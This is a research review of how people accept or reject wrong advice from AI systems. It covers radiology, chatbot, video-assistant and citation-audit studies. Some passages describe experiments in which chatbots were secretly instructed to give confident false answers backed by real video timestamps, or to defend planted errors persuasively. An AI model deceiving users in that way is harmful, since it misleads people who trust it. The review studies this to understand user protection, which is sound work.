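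Real experts do better, but they are far from safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. With each image, they saw a suggested classification on a standard scale, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

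| Radiologists' experience | Images classified correctly with a right suggestion | Images classified correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were only 2.6 points more accurate than the least experienced when the suggestion was right, but 25.7 points more accurate when it was wrong. Their advantage therefore seems to come from recognising errors, since general distrust would also have made them less accurate when the suggestion was right. But even the most experienced misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

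These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without advice. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without advice. Compared with that baseline, wrong AI recommendations significantly lowered accuracy, and right ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Experts may therefore resist errors partly because they can check an answer more quickly.

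The radiologists saw a suggested category rather than an argument from a chatbot. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the fluent language of generative models could plausibly make clinicians more likely to accept errors, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. The concern is reasonable, because the students in Jones and colleagues' study gave in much more often in conversation than after a bare hint. But an argument also gives an expert more to find fault with, so a mistaken chatbot could be more or less likely to mislead a radiologist than a mistaken category.

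### Knowledge of how language models fail

Not everyone can be trained as a radiologist, but people could learn in an afternoon that chatbots make things up. The evidence that knowing this helps is weak and comes mainly from *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, each talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

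In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, then revised it after talking with the chatbot. These tasks have no right answers, so the study measures how far people followed the chatbot's slant rather than whether they accepted an error.

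Participants shifted their budgets toward the chatbot's political leaning, even when it conflicted with their own. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Participants sent only five messages per conversation on average.

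Fisher and colleagues report that people who said they knew more about AI than the general public were somewhat less affected. The difference was clear in only one comparison, for Democrats' views on topics that conservatives usually support (p = .01), and marginal in two of the budget comparisons. The two tasks allow 12 comparisons of this kind. If these were independent and AI knowledge made no difference, the chance of at least one result as strong as p = .01 would still be about 11%.

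The analysis also may not measure protection. Fisher and colleagues report that they included AI knowledge in the statistical model as a control variable. The outcome was the change in opinion, with negative numbers for a liberal shift and positive numbers for a conservative one. The coefficient of −0.79 would then mean that Democrats who claimed more AI knowledge shifted in a more liberal direction than other Democrats, whichever chatbot they had used. Those who had used the liberal chatbot would have moved further towards its bias. To show protection, the researchers would need to test whether the chatbots' effects were smaller among people with more knowledge. They call the result a hypothesis for further research, though they also recommend AI education as a remedy.

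People who noticed the bias were not detectably less affected by it. When asked afterwards, 54% of participants who had used a biased chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. Guessing between yes and no would produce a similar figure, so many of this group may not have noticed anything during the conversation. Some may also have realised only when asked, after they had already changed their budget.

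The partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which people read before the conversation, had a much clearer effect. Knowing about a model's faults may therefore help most when people keep them in mind while reading the answer. It is less clear whether this knowledge would help people tell a model's errors from its correct answers, which requires some knowledge of the subject or a way to check.

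### Knowledge that people have but don't use

People can also know a fact and fail to use it, which psychologists call knowledge neglect. The classic demonstration is a 2015 paper by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. Fazio and colleagues found the same effect for false statements that contradicted what participants knew. For example, people who had already read that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots could find the claim more plausible, even if they knew that the skirt is called a kilt.

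Chatbot answers may have a similar effect because they are fluent and easy to read. Someone could accept an answer because it sounds right, without stopping to recall a fact that contradicts it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did something similar when they accepted explanations containing figures that refuted the answer, though they overlooked information on the screen rather than in their memory.

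But the comparison is limited. Fazio and colleagues studied how repetition changes ratings of truth, whereas a chatbot may state a falsehood only once and then support it with reasons. Rating a statement as slightly more true is also different from abandoning a known fact. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues' students had given their own answers and rated their confidence before they heard from the adviser, so those who changed a right answer had already consulted what they knew when the adviser persuaded them to change it.

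Knowledge neglect is therefore more relevant to everyday use, where people read the chatbot's answer before thinking of their own, than to experiments that ask people for their own answer first. A better test would measure what people know some days before showing them wrong advice, and would not ask for their answer before they see the advice.

### Whether people must already know the answer

Passerini and colleagues argue that people must already have the right answer to be reliably safe from misleading advice. They do not present this as a finding, and the experiments suggest that it is wrong in two ways.

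People can know the right answer and still follow wrong advice. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, most students who had seen the adviser proved right every time before gave up a right answer they had felt sure of. Passerini and colleagues partly anticipate this, writing that expertise doesn't guarantee protection and that professionals are often overconfident. They add that professionals may also make the opposite error and reject correct advice that conflicts with their beliefs.

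Second, people can reject wrong advice without already knowing the answer. Kim and colleagues asked questions so hard that few participants can have been sure of the answer beforehand, yet links to sources helped some participants reject wrong answers. These people needed only enough knowledge to understand a source and notice that it conflicted with the model's answer.

The experiments also make rejecting an error look harder than it often is. On a two-option question, anyone who rejects the wrong answer has to choose the right one. Outside the laboratory, a person who doubts a chatbot's claim about a drug can ask a pharmacist, so they can avoid being misled without knowing the right answer themselves.

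## People who can converse, search or consult the original

People who doubt a chatbot's answer can usually ask it another question, search the web or look at the original. Several experiments from 2026 let participants do this and recorded what they did. Those who looked at the original were much less likely to be misled, but many stopped looking once an assistant offered a quicker answer.

### Videos with an assistant that begins to deceive

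An excerpt of the story gave simulated users only slight protection. The closest human counterpart is an experiment with videos. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One question was how long after the museum opened the robbery took place (the answer is 30 minutes). Participants had three YouTube videos on each topic, under a minute long for some people and one to five minutes long for others. They could watch as much or as little as they liked before typing an answer.

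About a third of the participants had only the videos. Another third also had an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the same videos. The rest had the same assistant, but in the last of the three rounds its hidden instructions were to give false answers confidently and to mention real scenes and times. A false reply could therefore cite the moment in the video that contradicted it. In that round, only 8% to 10% of its replies were correct, compared with 84% to 97% when it was meant to help.

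The table shows the share of correct answers for the longer videos. Some of these figures were calculated from published differences. People count as having watched if they saw more than half of the segment that contained the answer. The last row weights the two groups by how often people watched in the last round.

| Longer videos | Videos only | Helpful assistant | Deceiving assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
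| Watched the relevant segment | 86% | 93% | 81% |
| Did not watch it | 50% | 85% | 17% |
| All answers (estimated) | 75% | 87% | 40% |

Accuracy was lower with the deceiving assistant than with no assistant, by 5.1 points among people who had watched the relevant segment and by 32.5 points among those who had not. For the short videos, the differences were 9.4 and 29.1 points.

Watching probably protected people a little less than it appears from these figures. In about half the cases where people in the deceived group watched the segment, they never asked the assistant, so it couldn't mislead them. If those people did as well as people without an assistant, the loss among people who both watched and asked was about twice as large, roughly 10 points for long videos and 19 for short ones. That is still far less than the loss among people who didn't watch. But participants chose whether to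 watch, and careful people may be both more likely to watch and harder to fool.

The assistant, however, was randomly assigned, and it affected whether people looked at the original at all. In the last round, people without an assistant had watched the relevant segment for 70% of their answers about long videos, compared with 36% for people with the deceiving assistant. This helps explain why overall accuracy was only about 40%, even though everyone could have found the right answer within a few minutes. Because everyone had the videos, the experiment can't show how much worse the deception would have been without them.

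People's confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant. Those who hadn't watched the relevant segment were only slightly less confident, even with the deceiving assistant, when they got more than four in five answers wrong.

A few people seem to have become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant segment for 15.7% of answers when it was deceiving them, compared with 7.9% when it was helping. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%, but this difference means little because the group with the deceiving assistant had already checked 13.3% of answers this way in the first round, before any deception.

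The two honest rounds may have made the deception more effective. Among people with the helpful assistant and long videos, the share of answers based on the assistant alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. Møller and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of deception after a period of good help. The effect would probably be smaller if an assistant deceived people from the start.

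### Who searches the web, and whether it helps

People usually have to find sources themselves. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with four options each. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

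The researchers took both the right and the wrong answers from the chatbot's own replies and edited them lightly. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The wrong answer named Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006, instead of bottlenose dolphins, which passed it in 2001.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. 82 participants visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but they were more likely to visit ordinary web pages if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited.

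Yazan and colleagues found that people with less trust in chatbots visited more outside sources, and they conclude that existing trust determines whether people check. But they measured trust after the task, when people who had checked could already have discovered that the chatbot was wrong half the time. Checking may therefore have partly caused the low trust.

More surprisingly, people who visited more ordinary web pages on a question were no more likely to answer it correctly. This held both when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. There are two reasons not to conclude that searching is useless:

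- The researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict, and picked the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the error. Real chatbots do repeat errors from the web, but they also invent things that a search would quickly expose.
- The statistical model adjusted for how hard people thought the question was for the chatbot, which they rated after answering. Someone who searched and found a mistake would probably give a higher rating. Adjusting for that rating removes some of the benefit that the search produced.

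People who consulted other AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to check a chatbot's answers. But the association was significant when the chatbot was right (p = .019) and not when it was wrong (p = .33), which is when a check matters most. People were also no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. Those who consult several AI systems may simply be better at answering such questions.

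Studies of searching have also had mixed results. In a medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues summarise, searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI and improved their accuracy. But people with the AI did worse overall than people without it, partly because they checked less. Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that searching for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

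Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a warm style makes people rely more on a chatbot. Half of the participants saw the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis and an opening of "Amazing question!". This roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong (odds ratio about 2.1, p = .030). The effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (odds ratio about 1.9), so a warm style seems to make people more agreeable in general, as the fluent explanation did in the invented table at the start. The paper presents the effect as particular to wrong answers because the result for right answers fell just short of significance (p = .057). The warm style had no significant effect on checking.

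The study also found that people who said they were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong (p = .012) and not significantly worse when it was right. This is consistent with selective protection, but it is only a correlation. By contrast, people who felt they knew the topic of the question were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer.

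### Advisers backed by an organisation

People may see even less reason to check a chatbot if it belongs to the airline, hospital or government office that ought to know the answer. There is hardly any direct evidence on this, so the literature review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* relied mostly on studies of AI search, simulated advice and similar tasks.

The review is most useful for separating three steps: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to let it affect a decision. By the review's classification, all 18 studies it compares examined the last step, but only six examined checking, two examined suspicion, and none examined all three.

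After their experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Participants were answering from memory and may have wanted to look observant. Still, vague suspicion seems to help little unless it leads people to the mistake.

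This is a problem for organisations that rely on general warnings. In one experiment in the review, Spearing and colleagues (2025) made people more sceptical of AI as a source without significantly reducing the influence of particular false claims. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had more success describing where a system tends to fail, which helped people detect errors in three tasks. A company could, for instance, tell customers that its chatbot often gets refund rules wrong. But no study in the review compared higher-risk and lower-risk topics, so it is unclear whether people would check more on the risky ones.

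In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misled a customer even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

Professionals who could easily check a language model's advice are also misled by it. By May 2026, one public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. A lawyer could have discovered some of these errors, such as invented court decisions, by looking them up.

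### Quotations from a text the reader can't see

Sometimes people can't consult the original, but the adviser can show them parts of it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge two-option questions about long stories they had not read. The stories came from QuALITY, the collection that Hou and colleagues used for their simulated users. In one condition, the judge could question a single human consultant, who had read the story and could reveal short quotations from it. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half.

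The judges were right in 74% of cases, from which we can calculate how much more often they adopted right advice than wrong advice. Let r be the share of right advice they adopted and w the share of wrong advice. As the consultant was right half the time and each question had two options, the judges' accuracy was (r + 1 − w)/2. Setting this to 0.74 gives r − w = 0.48, a truth advantage of 48 percentage points. Because r cannot exceed 1, the judges adopted at most 52% of the wrong answers.

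*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also included a single consultant, but used language models in that role. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. This protects the judge against invented quotations, but the consultant still decides which passages to show, and genuine quotations can give a false impression of the story. With only one consultant, nobody else can show the judge the passages it leaves out. The study by Michael and colleagues had no comparison group of judges without quotations, so we can't tell from it how much the quotations contributed to the judges' accuracy.

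### Comparing degrees of access

The truth advantage makes it possible to compare these judges with people in other experiments who had less to go on.

| What people had besides the answer | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Kim and colleagues) | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Three links (Kim and colleagues) | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| A conversation (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% | 10 points |
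| Their own requirements on the screen (Zheng and colleagues) | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| A conversation with quotations (Michael and colleagues) | – | – | 48 points |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that people judge advice better when evidence is easier to reach, although the order of the results is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues chose questions on which people's intuitions were often wrong. Jones and colleagues counted only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the person. Zheng and colleagues measured how often people accepted a whole reply unchanged, but some people asked for changes out of personal preference. Only the first two rows come from the same experiment, so only they show the effect of adding something.

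A small pilot by Zheng and colleagues more directly compared evidence on the screen with evidence people had to click to see. Each of 21 people saw one reply that broke a requirement in the text beside it and another that contradicted a source they could open. Six people found the first kind of error, and only one found the second. In the main experiment, where the sources contained no clue to the error, people who went straight to the recommendation opened at least one source for 46% of replies.

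Even when the text is on the screen, it protects only people who compare it with the answer. In the pilot, 15 of the 21 people missed an error that they could have found without opening anything.

### Whether follow-up questions expose errors

Asking the chatbot again is the easiest check, but it can work only if the chatbot can change its answer or the person has other information to test the answer against. Otherwise, asking again just gives the chatbot another chance to persuade them.

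In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed 77 people from two universities using a version of GPT-4 that had been instructed to defend false information. Participants took part online, on their own computers, and had 15 minutes for each of three kinds of task: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's hidden instructions contained a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 about Copenhagen. To defend the ranking, it might claim, for example, that matches were crucial on the moon because oxygen was limited.

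Some participants raised good objections, such as pointing out that there is no air on the moon. But Liu and colleagues found that pausing and then questioning the model in this way was typical of people who ended up relying on it heavily. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreements with the model and "it convinced me". So people can notice a problem, ask the model about it and still accept the error. The pattern covers only nine people, all in the ranking task, so it can't show how often objections fail.

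Liu and colleagues also logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying to find habits associated with overreliance. In the trip-planning task, people who kept more of the planted errors copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the model went back to its reply for item after item, while others read it once and then ranked the items themselves.

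Some of this is true almost by definition, since anyone who pastes a paragraph containing an error keeps the error unless they remove it. A more informative finding is that reading the task carefully before turning to the model was associated only with low or average overreliance. Several of the people who did this said they already had an outline in mind, which would have given them something to compare with the reply. But they may also have been more careful in other ways, and the study didn't test whether getting other people to read the task first would help.

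The chatbot in the study by Yazan and colleagues was not instructed to defend its first answer, and it could search the web before replying to a follow-up. Participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did (p = .037). This is the most favourable evidence for follow-up questions, but it combines cases where the chatbot's first answer was right with cases where it was wrong. When the first answer was wrong, the association was in the same direction but not significant (p = .11). Participants sent no messages on more than three quarters of the questions. Kim and colleagues suggested follow-up prompts to people using ChatGPT and also saw little benefit.

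Long conversations about a complicated problem are also difficult because the chatbot depends on what the person tells it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some discussed the case with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the researchers planted no errors in the chatbots' answers. Others used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

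When the models received the full description directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who talked with them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The comparison group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, although the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. These models are now old, and newer ones might respond with better questions. But the tested models could already identify relevant conditions from a full description, so greater medical knowledge alone would probably not solve the problem.

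A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. However, only 34.0% of all the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those people finally listed. After talking with the model, people were only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen among them at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that continuing a conversation could help or do harm. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and in seven of these the person added more symptoms later. In two other conversations, the model began with correct suggestions and then added wrong ones after the person gave more detail. Some people steered the conversation away from a mistake. One person held back a symptom to check independently whether the model's suggestions would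 fit it.

Conversation can also make people less careful even when the assistant makes no argument. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds reading the assistant's reply when it had first asked two questions about their preferences, compared with 81 seconds when it had asked nothing. They accepted 60% of the faulty replies unchanged if the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% if it concerned something else. The reply followed the preference they had just given, which may have made the whole paragraph look right.

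Conversation does more to make people accept advice than to expose its errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students adopted false answers far more often after a conversation than after a one-line hint. In the earlier trials, discussion increased acceptance of true answers even more, but that doesn't help someone whose adviser is wrong. Opening the original is usually a better way to check an answer than asking the same adviser again.

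## Observation of deployed products: do citations support the answer, and do people open them?

For most users of a chatbot or search engine, a link beside the answer is the closest thing to the original source. The link can expose an error only if the page exists, it addresses the claim and someone reads it. Journalists and researchers have checked the cited pages many times, but they have published much less about who reads them.

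### Links to missing or unrelated pages

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found each article within its first three results, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrongly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. In 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

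This shows how well the tools could trace a known article, which is not quite the same as whether their citations support an ordinary answer. Anyone who clicks a dead link at least learns that something is wrong, so the link is less dangerous to them than it looks, but it can still make the answer more credible to everyone else.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the EBU (an association of public broadcasters), came closer to everyday use. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them, such as a source that didn't support the claim or no source at all. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the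 overall rate would have been about 18%.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but don't support the claim. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine VRT pages but used only three. One of the unused pages was about abolishing first-class train seats.

The wording of the questions probably made Gemini look worse. Each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. The journalists may also have been stricter because they were judging how the products treated their own organisations. Both tests are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models.

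### How often the cited page supports the claim

Three audits from 2026 examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results:

- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. They used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the text into single claims and check them.
- Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi carried out for the New York Times. It used difficult factual questions from a collection called SimpleQA, and Oumi's own model checked the claims.
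- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. They checked the statements with an earlier Oumi model.

| Audit | Date of searches | What it checked | What had to contain the support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 98,020 claims | Any page the overview cited | 89.0% |
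| Webb | Early 2026 | 4,876 claims | The exact passages Google linked to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements | A page cited for that statement | 47.1% (56.7% after correction) |

The results differ partly because the audits used different rules. Suppose an overview cites eight pages, and Google links a sentence to the second page, but only the fifth confirms it. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The stricter rule better reflects what readers find when they follow the link beside a sentence. However, the stricter rule leaves out sentences without links, and Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation.

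Results also depend on whether an audit checks whole sentences or single claims. If one of a sentence's three facts is unsupported, the whole sentence may fail, whereas an audit of single claims would record one failure and two successes.

The subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in the 74 health overviews they checked. The HealthBench questions were unusually long, but the results were similar for questions of 44 words or fewer.

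The automatic checkers made mistakes as well. In a sample of 100 health statements, human coders found support for 67% and the Oumi model for 54%. The corrected figure of 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%) allows for this. Xu and colleagues couldn't check pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, their unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The rate for Google's overviews therefore depends on the rule and the question.

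### Support and truth

Whether a citation protects a reader from a wrong answer depends on what the cited page says. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims, conflicted with each other on 1.4% and didn't mention 7.0%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. A reader could correct that error by opening the page. But cited pages contradicted only about a quarter of the unsupported claims. When the page doesn't mention the claim, the reader learns that the citation is bad but not whether the claim is false.

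Overviews are often correct even when their citations don't fully support them. Webb reports that 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A reader who rejected every overview with an unsupported claim would therefore reject more than half of the correct ones.

Agnoli and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4.1 grade the health overviews against the doctors' criteria. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with the score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Errors in the two automatic measures would weaken any real correlation, so one may still exist. One possible explanation for the result is that Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and then finds pages to go with it, but the audit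 couldn't test this.

Some of the health errors were serious. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. Overviews cited no source more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%), although this pattern was weaker among the shorter questions.

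A cited page can also contain the same error as the answer. In the overviews that answered incorrectly, the linked passages supported about half of the claims, according to Webb. The analysis doesn't show whether the wrong answer was among them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives an example of each kind of error. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. For the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, it cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted, and gave 1987 instead of 1986. Opening the tourism page would have settled the first question, but a reader who opened only one of the pages cited for the museum might have seen the wrong year there too.

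More accurate answers don't always have better citations. Oumi compared Google's overviews for the same 158 questions before and after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The drop in wrong answers could be due to chance in such a small sample, but the rise in correct answers with an unsupported claim is more than three times its standard error if we treat the two rounds as independent.

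The quality of the cited websites seems to be a smaller problem. Xu and colleagues found that cited websites were more credible on average than the first page of search results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three. In the health audit, cited pages scored slightly lower than the top five results on four of six quality criteria. Readers therefore get sources roughly as good as those they would have clicked on before.

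### False stories from governments

A product can also repeat a falsehood that someone has deliberately spread online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test from mid-July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's overview rejected the premise.

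The chatbots debunked the false story in about three quarters of their answers to the 30 questions. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was right from the start, examined the claim accurately and reached the correct conclusion. Chatbots left the story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while AI summaries did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most.

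These results are encouraging for chatbots, but the test covered only 15 stories, and because all were false, it can't distinguish good judgment from general scepticism. Google also objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

In one case, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Readers could have discovered the problem by looking for the article, but the false attribution gave those who knew the magazine's reputation and didn't check an extra reason to believe the story.

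### How often people open the sources

Public evidence on clicks is mostly about ordinary search results rather than cited links. Xu and colleagues summarise a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, but did not make users more satisfied. Xu and colleagues also describe a study which estimated that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. On cited links, Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis as evidence that people rarely check an overview against its sources.

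A low click rate doesn't prove that people are being misled. Most answers to easy questions are right, and people lose nothing by not opening the links in those answers. They may also open links only when they doubt an answer or when it matters to them. And they can check answers without using the chatbot's links. People in Yazan and colleagues' experiment hardly used those links, so counting clicks on them would have missed nearly all of their checking.

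The more hopeful explanation holds only if people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Yazan and colleagues found no sign that they do. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent more time on wrong answers, but they may have spent the extra time only after opening a page.

### How many errors links could catch

The share of errors that links catch is the product of three probabilities:

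- the chance that someone opens a cited page when the answer is wrong
- the chance that the opened page contradicts the error
- the chance that the reader notices the contradiction and rejects the answer.

None of these rates can exceed 100%, so their product can't be larger than the smallest rate. If only 5% of people open a page when the answer is wrong, readers can catch at most 5% of errors by following links, however good the pages are.

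Click logs normally give the citation click rate for all answers, not for wrong answers alone. If the overall rate is k and the share of answers that are wrong is e, the click rate for wrong answers can be at most k/e, which it reaches if every click falls on a wrong answer. With k = 1% and e = 9%, the limit is about 11%. If k is larger than e, the overall rate sets no limit.

The following table is an illustration, not an estimate for any product. The 1% click rate, 50% chance of a contradiction and 40% chance of noticing it are assumptions. The 9% error rate is Webb's figure for difficult factual questions, and the 26% is how often participants opened a link in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

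| Illustrative case | Opens a page when the answer is wrong | Page contradicts the error | Reader notices | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% click rate, the same for right and wrong answers | 1% | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 1% click rate, all clicks on wrong answers | 11% | 50% | 40% | 2.2% |
| People click as often as in the laboratory | 26% | 50% | 40% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory click rate, perfect pages and readers | 26% | 100% | 100% | 26% |

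Clicking only when in doubt makes links eleven times as useful in this example, but people still catch only about one error in 45 by using them. Even if every linked page exposed the error and every reader who opened it noticed, nearly three quarters of the errors would go uncaught at the laboratory click rate. People may reject some of those errors for other reasons, such as prior knowledge. The calculation also leaves out people who believe an error more firmly because it has a link, so the net benefit of links could be smaller than the figures in the last column, and links could even do harm.

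Browsing data can't show whether citations protect people from wrong answers, because they don't record beliefs. Someone who reads a wrong answer and closes the page may have believed it, dismissed it or already known better, and the log would look the same in each case. A record that someone opened a cited page doesn't show that they read the relevant paragraph, let alone changed their mind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what overviews say and cite, but not whether readers believe the errors. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people what they believe before and after an ordinary search, and asking beforehand might make them more careful.

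## Why context protects in some cases and not in others

Click records show what people do with a wrong answer but not why, and some of the experimental results are also hard to explain. Links reduced errors although most people ignored them. An adviser's bad record made no difference until people saw the correct answers, and a short conversation led many people to give up answers they felt sure of. People may weigh the evidence sensibly but have no good way to judge the adviser. They may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort, take signs of quality at face value, or give in to skilful persuasion. These explanations could all be true at once, but they predict different things about when context should help.

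### Weighing the evidence

Suppose that people combine their own view with the adviser's in the way probability theory recommends. On a two-option question, they start with the odds that their own answer is right. If an adviser who is right with probability r disagrees with them, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − r)/r

If the adviser agrees, they multiply by r/(1 − r) instead. The rule assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the user's.

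Someone who is 90% sure of an answer has odds of 9 to 1. If an adviser they consider 90% reliable disagrees, the odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. An independent source that is 95% reliable then multiplies or divides the odds by 19, which raises their confidence to 95% if the source supports their answer and lowers it to 5% if it supports the adviser's.

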